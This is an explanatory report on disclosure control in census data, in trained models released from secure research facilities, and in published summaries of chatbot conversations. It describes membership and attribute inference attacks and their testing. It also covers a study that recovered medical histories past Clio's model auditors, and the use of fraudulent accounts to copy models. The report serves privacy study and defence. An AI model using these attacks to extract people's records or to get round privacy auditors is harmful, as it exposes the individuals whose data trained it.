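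The 1980 Census was the last to produce a redistricting file without noise, so it gives some idea of what a new one might contain. Officials told the conference that the 1980 file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block figures for only some areas. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves disclosure review back towards the standards of that time, which the Bureau itself had called insufficient.

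Bureau leaders said they were not discontinuing any product. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that they conceded the ban would make some data impossible to publish. Both statements can be true, because the bureau could keep publishing a table after removing half its rows.

Critics also objected to how the department made the decision. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) points out that the public had no chance to comment, and says the order is unprecedented as far as the center knows. According to Quinterno, the department maintains that it made a policy choice, which does not require outside review. Several professional associations have jointly asked the department to rescind the order, according to the DC Sociological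 Society's *Update on Commerce Department data confidentiality policy* (2026).

The Census Bureau already had a more open process under way. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes a working group that spent a year developing principles for comparing very different methods. The group presented the principles publicly, revised them in response to feedback and published them in a journal. The order ruled out a category of methods while that research was continuing.

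The most serious suspicion is that the order is a pretext for removing questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. Jarosz and colleagues make this charge, and report that leaked planning documents cite the order as a reason for the removal. The reported plan would go much further than the order requires, because the order covers only what the agencies publish and does not mention what they ask. If the Bureau could not safely publish race for each block, it could still collect the answers and publish them for larger areas.

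### What has happened to the data

The first big delay affected the American Community Survey, which is the only source of local figures for most of its 40 or so topics, including income, commuting and health insurance. The Bureau normally publishes one-year figures in September and five-year figures in December. The one-year figures cover areas with at least 65,000 people, and a smaller set of one-year tables covers areas with at least 20,000. The five-year figures cover places of every size.

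On 4 August, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 one-year figures. It was looking for methods that complied with the order and hoped to publish later in the year. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary blaming the order for what it called an indefinite delay. The figures came out on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual.

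On the day of the release, CTData, a Connecticut data organisation, compared a sample of tables containing small numbers with those from the previous four years. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) reports no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or missing data.

This result is reassuring about large areas, but it doesn't show what will happen in a town of 2,000. The comparison also couldn't show how well the new figures protect people. If the Bureau removed the noise and published the same detail, it must have found another form of protection, decided that the noise had been unnecessary, or accepted more risk, and outsiders cannot tell which from the tables.

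Some differences from earlier years will come from changes to the survey rather than from the order. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Sets Oct. 29 Release for 2025 American Community Survey* (2026) explains that the Bureau also changed the survey's content on education, health insurance, work and several other topics in 2025. Anyone who finds a jump in one of those series will have to work out whether the changed questions or the new disclosure rules caused it.

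The five-year figures will be a better test. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027 but did not name a day. These figures will combine four years of answers protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones. Jarosz and colleagues say the first five-year figures to rely entirely on the new methods will be those for 2029.

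The Bureau's leaders described different plans for other products in August:

| Product | Expected effect of the order |
|---|---|
| Main economic indicators | Little change, because most already use suppression |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Bureau looking for an alternative to noise |
| Employment data from state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues until about 12 states revise agreements that require it |
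| Small-area income and poverty estimates | No change expected |
| 2030 Census | Trial data in 2027 and decisions in 2028 |

County Business Patterns may lose the most local detail, because suppression removed most of its figures for individual industries in each county before the Bureau switched it to noise. Jarosz and colleagues say the trial release for the 2030 Census will include a simulated version of the unprotected data. Outsiders could then measure the errors and the protection directly, which they could not do with the real 2020 answers.

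### Judging risk without a running total

Cook said the Bureau had not changed its interpretation of Title 13, which rules out tables that would let someone identify people by reconstructing their records. Staff will assess the risk of products case by case. But the order removes the privacy-loss budget, which the Bureau had used to add up risk across releases. Hart points out that the Bureau has not said what will replace it.

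Coarsening requires such a replacement because it does not prevent differencing. If one table shows 412 residents aged 18 to 64 and another shows 411 aged 20 to 64, one resident is 18 or 19. Poverty tables for the same two age groups would show whether that resident is poor.

With differential privacy, each table would have used part of a fixed budget, whether or not anyone noticed the mismatch between the age bands. Without it, somebody has to find the dangerous combinations of tables. Staff could require every table to use the same age groups, or attack their own tables before publishing them, as they did with the 2010 Census after its release. Such a test covers only the attacks that staff think of and the outside data they have. Officials acknowledged in Boston that advances in AI make this kind of risk harder to estimate.

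Even without a formal limit, the Bureau's tables could be safer than those of 2020 if it coarsens them enough, because the 2020 privacy-loss budget was large. But the old limit was a published number that outsiders could criticise, and many did. They can't scrutinise a case-by-case assessment in the same way unless the Bureau publishes it. The White House budget office was due to draft a rule in August 2026 that would require public risk assessments for decisions about releases.

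### Who may overrule the reviewers

The order shows that the department can overrule the review board and the executives above it. The board had approved noise for economic tables in 1998, and the executives had chosen differential privacy in 2017. The Commerce Secretary ended both practices with this short order.

Hart argues that political officials should decide how much risk is acceptable and whether accuracy comes first, and that the agency's technical staff should decide how to achieve that. The order only partly follows this division. It makes the policy choice to put accuracy first, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk open and dictates the methods. At least three speakers at the conference objected to this. The department could instead have required that users be able to see or measure every alteration, and let staff find methods that met the requirement.

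The order's defenders can answer that technical staff had sometimes overstepped their role by presenting the choice of epsilon as a technical matter. That is a good argument for having officials decide how much risk to accept, but it does not explain why officials should also choose the method.

It is also unclear how independently the Bureau interpreted the order. The Bureau says the department developed the policy with the Under Secretary's office and with technical guidance from the Bureau. Lachanski, who explained the ban on swapping, had been a senior adviser in that office until the Census Bureau (2026) announced Lachanski's move to deputy director on 12 June, eight days after the order. This doesn't show that anyone pressured the board, and the board's reading of swapping as noise matches long-standing usage.

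Reviewers who face pressure in future will have one fewer rule to appeal to. On 19 August, the department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). It did not announce the change.

The order can stop the board from approving noise, but it cannot override Title 13, so publishing an unsafe table is still illegal. If members think a table needs noise to be safe, they can still ask for broader categories or vote to withhold it.

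## Trained AI models leaving secure research facilities

In a secure research facility, a researcher might train a model on thousands of patients' records to predict who will need to go into hospital. Staff can check figures on the model's accuracy like any other result. But doctors elsewhere can use the model only if it leaves the facility. Its file may contain millions of numbers, none of which is a count or an average that staff could compare with a limit. Some facilities have therefore begun to attack models before releasing them, to see what data they can extract, whereas the Census Bureau attacked its 2010 tables only after publishing them.

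### How a model can carry people's records

*Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a saved model can contain more than its weights. The file can also include variable names, details of how the training went and, for some types of model, actual training records. A *k-nearest-neighbours* model, for example, makes predictions about a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to keep its training records. A *support vector machine*, which draws a boundary between two groups, keeps the records closest to the boundary. A researcher could easily export one of these models without realising that it contains patient records.

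Other models don't store records but can still reveal them. A *decision tree* sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60 and whether they have diabetes, and makes the same prediction for everyone in the same group. These groups work like the cells of a table. If a group contains only one patient, the tree's prediction for that group is what happened to that patient.

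In more complex models, the signs are harder to see. A model's predictions are often more confident for people whose records it was trained on than for similar people whose records it wasn't. In *membership inference*, an attacker who has someone's details enters them, sees how confident the prediction is, and guesses whether that person was in the training data. This can be harmful by itself. If all the training records came from an HIV clinic, for example, knowing that someone was among them reveals a diagnosis. In *attribute inference*, the attacker already knows most of a person's record and uses the model to work out a missing item.

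A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a model's weights. Output checkers have never been able to do much about determined fraud, but a large model has far more room for hidden data than a table does.

### What facilities were doing about it

Jefferson and colleagues reported in 2021 that interviews with 14 UK facilities and 6 in other countries had found no mature processes or tools for checking AI models, and little understanding of how to check them. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results and counts 22 participants. Eight facilities prohibited researchers from exporting AI models, five were willing to consider it, and five allowed it even though the interviews had found no mature way to check the models.

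None of the participants reported a breach serious enough to notify the authorities. That is only slightly reassuring, because few models had left the facilities, and a facility would probably not find out if someone attacked a model after it left.

The interviews led to the GRAIMATTER project, which published its recommendations as the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022). According to a summary by Brännvall and colleagues, the paper advises against releasing types of model that contain training records. It also suggests checking that a model's file is far smaller than the data used to train it. For other models, staff should run simulated membership and attribute inference attacks before release. These tests require records that the researcher has never seen, so the facility should set some aside at the start.

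The project's experiments showed why staff have to test each model. Many settings that seemed safe with one dataset were very unsafe with another. A fixed list of approved settings, similar to the minimum-count rule for tables, would therefore have let unsafe models through.

Few output checkers have the skills to review a trained model. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a paper for facility managers about the risks, calls this work "very much a specialist activity". In Alves and Ritchie's scheme for sorting outputs, a trained model is a "stranger", a type of output that needs an expert to review it.

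### SACRO-ML

Some of that expertise is now built into software. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free package that shares some developers with the table checker ACRO. Researchers use both tools as they work, rather than after they have a finished file.

Before a researcher uses computing time to train a model, SACRO-ML compares the chosen settings with limits that the facility has stored in a file the researcher can't edit. It warns the researcher if a setting falls outside those limits. One such setting is the smallest group a decision tree may create. The default in widely used software is one person, so a researcher who changes nothing may produce a disclosive model. SACRO-ML also detects whether someone has changed the settings after training to make a risky model look safe.

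After training, it runs simulated attacks. The main membership test is the *likelihood ratio attack* (LiRA). The tester trains many *reference models* of the same kind on random parts of the data, so that any given patient's record is in the training data for some of them but not others. The tester can then see how much difference that record makes.

Suppose a patient with a rare combination of illnesses recovered. Reference models trained without this patient's record estimate the chance of recovery at about 40%, and those trained with it estimate about 90%. If the model awaiting release estimates 88%, the patient was almost certainly in its training data. For a typical patient, both groups of reference models might estimate 90%, because hundreds of similar patients lead to the same prediction. The attacker then cannot tell whether that patient was included.

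LiRA represents the best attacks known now, but someone may invent a better one after the model has left the facility. SACRO-ML therefore adds a "worst-case" test, in which the attacker learns from the model's answers about people known to be in or out of the training data. Hardly any real attacker would have this information, so the test may exaggerate the danger, but it leaves some margin for later attacks.

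To test for attribute inference, SACRO-ML gives the attacker a patient's whole record except for one item, such as whether the patient smokes. The attacker tries each possible answer and picks the one that makes the model most confident, or gives up if no answer stands out. The software compares the attack's success rate for people in the training data with its rate for people outside it. If those rates are 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a leak, because a useful model will always allow some good guesses about people in general. When the missing item is a number, a guess within 10% counts as correct, a margin borrowed from the rules for suppressing cells in business tables.

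Finally, SACRO-ML writes a report for the output checker, who decides whether to release the model. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the paper describing SACRO-ML gives no margins of error for its attack results, although GRAIMATTER had recommended them.

### Why an average misleads

Researchers who study these attacks have often reported an average success rate. Suppose a tester runs an attack on 1,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. The attack classifies 10 people correctly with certainty and guesses at random for the other 990. It will be right about 505 times, or 50.5%, which looks no better than tossing a coin, even though the attacker knows for certain whether each of those 10 people was in the training data.

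An output checker would never approve a table just because its average cell was large enough. Smith and colleagues make the same comparison and say the focus on averages comes from not understanding how facilities assess risk.

A better measure counts how many training records an attack identifies when it is allowed to wrongly flag only a very small share of records outside the training data, such as one in a thousand. Even this measure can understate the risk to the most exposed records. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack held to that standard found 4% of the training records overall, but found the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. People with unusual records are often the most at risk, as they were in the census reconstruction.

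### How well cheap checks predict costly ones

Running LiRA properly can require training 50 to 100 extra models for each model a researcher wants to release. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) tested whether checks that need less computation could replace some of this testing. The study covered single decision trees and two methods that combine many trees, random forests and XGBoost. It used LiRA to attack models built from more than 73,000 combinations of model type, settings and dataset, using six datasets, most of them medical.

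Absolute risk varied across datasets, but the riskiest settings tended to be the same. The study therefore derived a few simple rules from one dataset of intensive-care patients. One rule flags any decision tree that can have more than seven levels, split groups as small as 15 people and end in groups of seven or fewer. The study then tested whether the rules could predict, without training any models, which settings would be among the riskiest 20% on the other five datasets.

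| Type of model | Average accuracy | Share of high-risk settings caught | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.4% | 86–98% | 68–77% |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 87–95% | 80–87% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% | 78–94% | 76–92% |

Accuracy makes these rules look better than they are, as it does for the systems that predict checkers' decisions, because a rule that never gave a warning would be right 80% of the time. The third column matters more to a facility. It shows that the rules missed between 2% and 22% of the riskiest settings, depending on the dataset and type of model.

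False alarms did little harm to researchers' work, because researchers could usually avoid the flagged settings without making their models noticeably worse. In one example with random forests, ruling out the flagged settings lowered the best model's score by 0.005 and the attack's score by 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The study also tested a second set of checks that need little computing. These are applied to the finished model and come directly from the review of tables and regressions. They test whether the model has too many adjustable numbers for the amount of data, whether it puts very few people in any group, and whether it predicts anyone's outcome with complete certainty. When a model had all of these faults, LiRA nearly always found some risk, but it also found risk in many models with none of them. Both sets of checks can therefore give a facility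 good reason to reject a model or ask for safer settings, but neither can show that a model is safe.

The rules are also limited because the study ranked settings by a measure that averages over everyone in the data, although this measure usually rose and fell with the others. On the two stricter measures, which allow very few false alarms, LiRA did significantly better than chance for only 451 and 97 of the roughly 73,600 combinations, respectively. Most of the models may have been safe by these measures, or the datasets, several of which had fewer than 2,000 people, may have been too small to tell.

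### The European standard

European law sets a demanding standard for such tests. If a model is anonymous, data protection law does not apply to it, and anyone may copy and use it freely. The draft guidelines that the EDPB published in July 2026 say that information is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation**: it contains no combination of details that belongs to only one person.
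- **No Linkage**: nobody can match it with information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No Inference**: nobody can use it to learn something specific about a person that depends on that person's own data.

Information that fails one criterion isn't automatically personal, but it needs further analysis. An organisation can do this analysis separately for each likely recipient, based on what that recipient knows and can do, or take the simpler, stricter approach of ignoring differences between recipients.

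For a trained model, the third criterion usually matters most. Under the guidelines, a model summarizes patterns in its training data, and someone could query it to learn about an individual. The EDPB's test for this criterion compares a release made with a person's records to one made without them, much as LiRA does with its reference models.

Under the guidelines, a dataset is also anonymous only if re-identification is very unlikely for every person in it, not just on average. An attack can succeed by identifying just one person, but only if the attacker can tell which result is correct. For example, working out one employee's salary doesn't count as a success if the attack gives wrong answers for everyone else and the attacker can't tell them apart from the right one. Critics of the census reconstruction made a similar argument.

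Two other provisions make it harder to release a model. A contract that forbids the recipient to identify anyone carries less weight than a legal ban, so it can only supplement technical protection. If better attacks later make identification likely, the information becomes personal again. An organisation can then restrict access to a dataset it still holds, but it can't recall a model that others have copied.

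### What a failed attack proves

The guidelines require organisations to document their testing, but do not explain how to design a test or how much weight to give a good result. In November 2026, Brännvall and colleagues at a Swedish research institute called for re-identification tests to meet the standards that laboratories apply to measurements. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiments, but it includes a calculation of how much a test can miss.

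Suppose a tester runs an attack to detect whether a model was trained on particular people's records, and tries it on 1,000 people whose records were used. The attack wrongly flags one in a thousand people whose records were not used, so it will flag about one of these 1,000 by chance even if the model leaks nothing. In that case, it will flag three or more 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, the tester therefore needs at least four flags to conclude that the model leaks.

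For a 95% chance of getting four flags, about seven of the 1,000 people would have to be exposed, even if the attack catches every exposed person. If it catches only one in ten, the number rises to about 68. Testing more people lets the tester detect a smaller percentage of exposed people, but not a smaller number. With 100,000 people and an attack that catches everyone exposed, the smallest detectable share is 0.036%, or 36 people. A tester can therefore honestly report "no leak found" while several patients are at risk, although the guidelines require protection for all of them.

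The result also depends on how much computing power the tester uses. In an earlier study of an image dataset, Brännvall found that one attack identified 12.9% of training records when it used 64 reference models, with a false alarm rate of 1%. With 8 reference models, it identified either 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on a technical choice in the calculation. A facility with limited computing power could therefore approve a model that more thorough testing would lead it to reject.

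Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to try each method on cases where they know the answer, and to report the smallest leak it could have found. One way is to add invented records to the training data, made as easy to expose as possible, and count how many the attack finds. If it misses them, its failure to find real people's records is little evidence that those records are safe. They also recommend that testers choose their attacks and pass marks in advance, and that testers be independent of whoever decides on the release.

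Some researchers think the danger is overstated. In a 2026 review, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer set out five conditions that a membership inference attack would have to meet to be a real threat, including working on a well-trained model and making almost no false accusations. No attack they reviewed met all five. Sánchez and Jebreel had also questioned attacks on census data. The 2026 review is a good reason not to treat every small statistical signal as a breach, but a facility that releases a model permanently also has to consider future attacks.

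A facility can require the researcher to train the model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training and limits what any attack can learn, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The facility then doesn't have to rely on testing the model against particular attacks. But as with the 2020 Census, a strict limit reduces accuracy, and researchers training large models often choose a looser limit that gives much weaker protection. Testing is still useful in such cases, because the guarantee sets a maximum for what the model could leak, and a test attack shows a minimum for what it does leak.

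### Release it, answer queries or keep it inside

Once a facility releases a model, the recipient can attack it again whenever a new method or a new leak of outside data appears, so the facility has to put all the protection in place before release. If a patient later withdraws consent, the facility can't remove that patient's influence from the copies. Retraining the original may not protect everyone either. In another experiment that Brännvall and colleagues describe, researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. Some people whose records had been safe then became exposed.

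The facility could instead keep the model and answer outsiders' queries, which would let it retrain the model or shut it down if someone finds a new attack. But the best-established membership attacks need only a model's answers, so hiding the weights alone does not prevent them. Giving only a prediction such as "high risk", without a percentage, makes an attack harder but not impossible. Limits on queries can fail if one person opens many accounts, as with Australia's census tables. Anthropic has reported that people trying to copy its models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

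Keeping the model inside the secure facility is the safest choice for the patients whose records trained it. Researchers can still publish its accuracy, but no doctor elsewhere can use it, and other scientists can't check the results without access.

A compromise is to send the model only to another organisation with similar controls. Brännvall and colleagues argue that if the data are anonymous for the people working inside the facility, a model trained on them is also anonymous for a recipient with no extra information or resources. They reason that a model can't contain more about the patients than the data did. But the recipient has to stay without such extras for as long as it keeps the model. A hospital that treated some of the same patients wouldn't qualify even at the start, because it already knows who they are.

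The right choice also depends on the model. A formula with five coefficients, based on several thousand patients, is hardly different from the regressions that output checkers have long passed as safe, so full attack testing would probably waste time. Findata, the Finnish authority for health data, starts with a form of 28 questions about the model and its training, only one of which is about whether anyone has tested it against attacks. A facility could use such a form to pass the simplest models and save its experts for those with enough weights to memorise a patient's data. Brännvall and colleagues have asked the EDPB whether a form alone is enough to show that a model is anonymous under European law.

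## Published summaries of what people ask chatbots

The companies that run chatbots publish statistics about people's conversations, even though sensitive details can appear anywhere in the text. Someone who wants help with a CV, for example, may paste in a name, an address and a whole work history. The Census Bureau knows where the sensitive details are in its data because a census form has separate boxes for items such as age and race.

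### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, is the best documented of these systems. Tamkin and colleagues describe its steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done. Anthropic calls each question a *facet*. The instructions tell the model to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
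3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model, the *auditor*, rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.
6. Clio sorts the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen.

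"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" describes a system that groups chatbot conversations by topic. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the request in a group called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", under a heading about social media and a broader one about digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49.

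### How much private information gets through

The auditor uses a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify an individual, and a 2 means it could identify a specific organisation or small community. A 3, which passes, means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor at three stages on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

| Stage | Share rated 1 or 2 |
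|---|---|
| Original conversations | About 10% |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% |
| Descriptions of groups | None |

To test the auditor, researchers added invented private details to some of a set of harmless group descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly and got about 25 wrong.

All three figures in the table depend on the auditor, so a kind of leak that it cannot recognise would be missing from all of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the layers might fail together. For the last figure, the auditor also checked fewer than 5,000 items, because each description covers many conversations. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with 100 descriptions, the true rate of leaks could still be about 3%.

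Independent researchers have since found that these layers can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Model auditors missed major leaks.

The auditor also rates each description by itself. Like the table checker ACRO, it has no record of what the company has already published.

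### Whether the descriptions are right

To check the summaries, Anthropic staff had to read some conversations. They compared 200 with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. A second test used 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, sorted into 20 categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category. On a similar set about harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly.

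These tests covered only what conversations were about. In August 2026, Anthropic warned researchers in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* not to cite the accuracy figures for facets that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings. If a facet requires the model to say what went wrong in each conversation, with no option to answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every one. The model can also exaggerate, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy".

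Such errors are hard to catch because almost nobody is allowed to read the conversations. Outsiders discovered the Census Bureau's altered ages by comparing two products made from the same records, but people who use Clio's results rarely have a second source to compare them with. Anthropic had outside researchers first try their questions on WildChat, where they could read the original conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

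### Small groups and subtraction

In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed not analyzing data by geography as one of Clio's safeguards. Early the next year, Anthropic began publishing data on how people use Claude for work. In September 2025 it added figures for more than 150 countries and every US state, using IP addresses to locate users. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum sizes: 15 conversations from 5 accounts for a country or a combination of country and task, and 500 conversations from 250 accounts for a group of similar requests.

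These rules set minimum counts but don't limit the share that one contributor can supply. One account could supply 11 of the 15 conversations, or 251 of the 500. A random sample will rarely contain that many from one person, but one person can have many accounts. Utah ranked just behind Washington, DC in use per person, but Appel and colleagues noticed that a notable fraction of its activity might come from coordinated abuse.

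Other companies choose different limits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study of conversations with its Copilot chatbot, reports only figures that cover more than 200 users.

The next release, in January 2026, was more detailed. It added five new measures of use, and Anthropic (2026) called it its most comprehensive data so far. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* shows that the files break down each task by other characteristics, such as whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. Conversations that Clio filters out for privacy or could not classify go into a "not classified" category, and the percentages for each task add up to 100%.

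Suppose a task has 200 conversations, of which 120 are for work, 70 for coursework and 10 for personal use. Clio hides the personal-use figure because it is below 15, but the 10 conversations are then counted as "not classified". If the model classified every conversation, a reader can work out that all 10 were personal. A statistical agency would hide a second figure to prevent this.

Anthropic acknowledges that readers can sometimes work out a hidden count by elimination. It doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless the count exposes an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That position is reasonable for most of its tables, since learning that 10 unnamed people used Claude for a hobby harms nobody. The position is weaker for an unusual task in a small country, where a reader might guess who the users are.

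Anthropic has a better defence against subtraction between releases. Each of its 2026 outside studies used a new random sample from a fixed period, so subtracting one study's figures from another's would not isolate anyone. Readers also can't be sure that a particular person's conversations are in a sample. A census lacks both protections, because it is meant to include everyone and its thousands of tables describe the same people. Anthropic says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on one sample. But the tables within a single release already share a sample, and readers can compare those.

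### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT avoided one of Clio's problems by counting messages in categories that the researchers had chosen, instead of publishing descriptions of groups that a model had found. *How people are using ChatGPT* says that OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. Software removed personal details before models sorted the messages, and no human read them. A count of messages in a fixed category can't include someone's name, so the remaining risks are the familiar ones for tables. However, researchers may overlook a use of ChatGPT if they didn't think to create a category for it.

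The study also needed facts that users had not typed into ChatGPT, such as their jobs and education. Linking these facts to conversations makes people easier to identify, so OpenAI did the linking in a *data clean room*, a secure environment that accepts only approved queries. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* explains that the researchers received results only for groups. They learned, for example, that 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree were about work, compared with 48% from those with a graduate degree.

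This arrangement resembles a secure research facility, except that the researchers never see individual records. It controls who can ask what, but each approved answer still gives readers more information to combine. OpenAI has since started a series called OpenAI Signals, which reports usage by country and, "where privacy thresholds allow", by smaller areas such as US states.

### A guarantee for written summaries

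Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to apply differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used in 2020, to detailed written descriptions. Six months later, a Google team found a way to do it by giving up much of the detail. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts as Clio does, by summarising and grouping conversations, but adds noise when choosing each group's centre and counting its members. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most common keywords to the model that writes the published summary.

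The writing model is never given a conversation, so it can't repeat a private detail from one. The guarantee holds whatever the models output, whereas Clio's protection depends on models following their instructions.

Liu and colleagues measured how much topic coverage Urania lost by checking how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total below is the sum of the privacy losses from all the steps.

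| Total ε | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. The strictest setting still allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of up to 148 (e⁵), and the loosest by a factor of up to 24 million.

When another model compared the two systems' summaries, it preferred those from Urania 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems' summaries averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when models scored them separately. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio copy filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Urania can also publish a summary of an empty group. If noise lifts the group's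 count above the minimum size, the system fills the group with random keywords, much as the 2020 Census method put people in empty blocks.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell if one sensitive conversation was among 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio copy. With only 200 runs, chance could typically move either score by about 0.04, so the case for Urania rests on its proof, not on this test.

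The proof protects each conversation separately, but a user can have many. For someone with 10 conversations in the data, an ε of 5 becomes a limit of 50, which offers almost no protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work, along with the problem of publishing continually as new conversations arrive.

Google has nevertheless begun using the method. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to real requests to Google's image generator, some of which involve pictures of users or their families. Other methods offer similar guarantees, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five.

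### Groups and enforcement

The customs tables of Arab Americans identified nobody, and a similar release could pass all of these systems' checks. Under Anthropic's privacy rules for published data, it is a harm if a reader learns something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation. The rules exclude patterns among large numbers of anonymous users, and the people who design and approve each study are responsible for wider concerns about groups. For instance, a region's government might be interested in a table showing that people there often ask how to emigrate, even though the table describes thousands of people. Differential privacy would not prevent this because it is designed to preserve patterns in large groups.

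Chatbot companies also use conversations for purposes other than statistics. Anthropic runs a version of Clio to find users who break its rules. This version has no minimum group sizes and no auditor, and a few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines, but says it does not ban anyone automatically on the basis of a Clio group. The company has good reasons to look for misuse, but it can't promise its users, as the Bureau promises respondents, to use what they write only for statistics.

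### Who decides what to publish

Anthropic's review became more like a statistical agency's in 2026, when the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff checked the questions. The company then ran Clio, and staff read every group description before the researchers saw it. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. Those figures exclude one Oxford facet, which staff dropped because a badly worded question had probably produced misleading results.

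The final decision belonged to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which also ran the programme. The Census Bureau's review board has a similar weakness, since most of its members come from divisions that want to publish, but a separate committee of executives oversees it. Microsoft's Copilot study also went through an internal review. OpenAI's study had an outside co-author, who does not count as an independent reviewer.

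To test its 2026 release, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks, the group descriptions it planned to publish and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic did not consider this a breach, because many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes "substantially", but has not given the new minimums.

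Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. In the appendix reporting the audit, Anthropic had already judged that the kind of attack they have in mind would take far more effort than it was worth. The attack on the copy of Clio used artificial conversations, so it doesn't show that anyone has exposed a real user. But Anthropic now publishes more data and plans to admit more researchers, which gives attackers more to work with.

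The appendix gives Anthropic's summary of the audit, not the auditors' own report. It doesn't include the number of altered or removed groups that involved privacy rather than misuse, or the number of times staff found a private detail that the auditor model had missed. The second number would be the best available measure of how well the model works on real conversations. Staff read every description, so Anthropic could count the misses and publish the total without revealing anything about a user.

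## Reviewing a chatbot's answers one at a time

Anthropic's staff could read every group description in the 2026 studies before the outside researchers saw it, but no company could do that with all of a chatbot's answers. In 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If a program picked out 0.05% of them for a person to read, and each took ten minutes, which is roughly what a typical request takes at OpenSAFELY, the reading would keep about 26,000 people busy full-time.

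Machines therefore do nearly all of the reviewing, while the user waits. Anthropic describes its classifiers, programs that score text for dangerous content, as one of several safeguards. The others include training the model to behave safely, controlling who has access, and monitoring conversations afterwards.

Most published measurements of these layers concern help with weapons, hacking and similar dangers. Such help need not involve anyone's confidential information, so it isn't disclosure in the statistical sense. But the same kinds of layer would have to stop a chatbot from revealing someone's medical history, so their error rates are a guide to what review at this speed can do.

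### Training a model to refuse

During training, a developer rewards the model for declining some requests and answering others. The model learns a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden answers that somebody could inspect.

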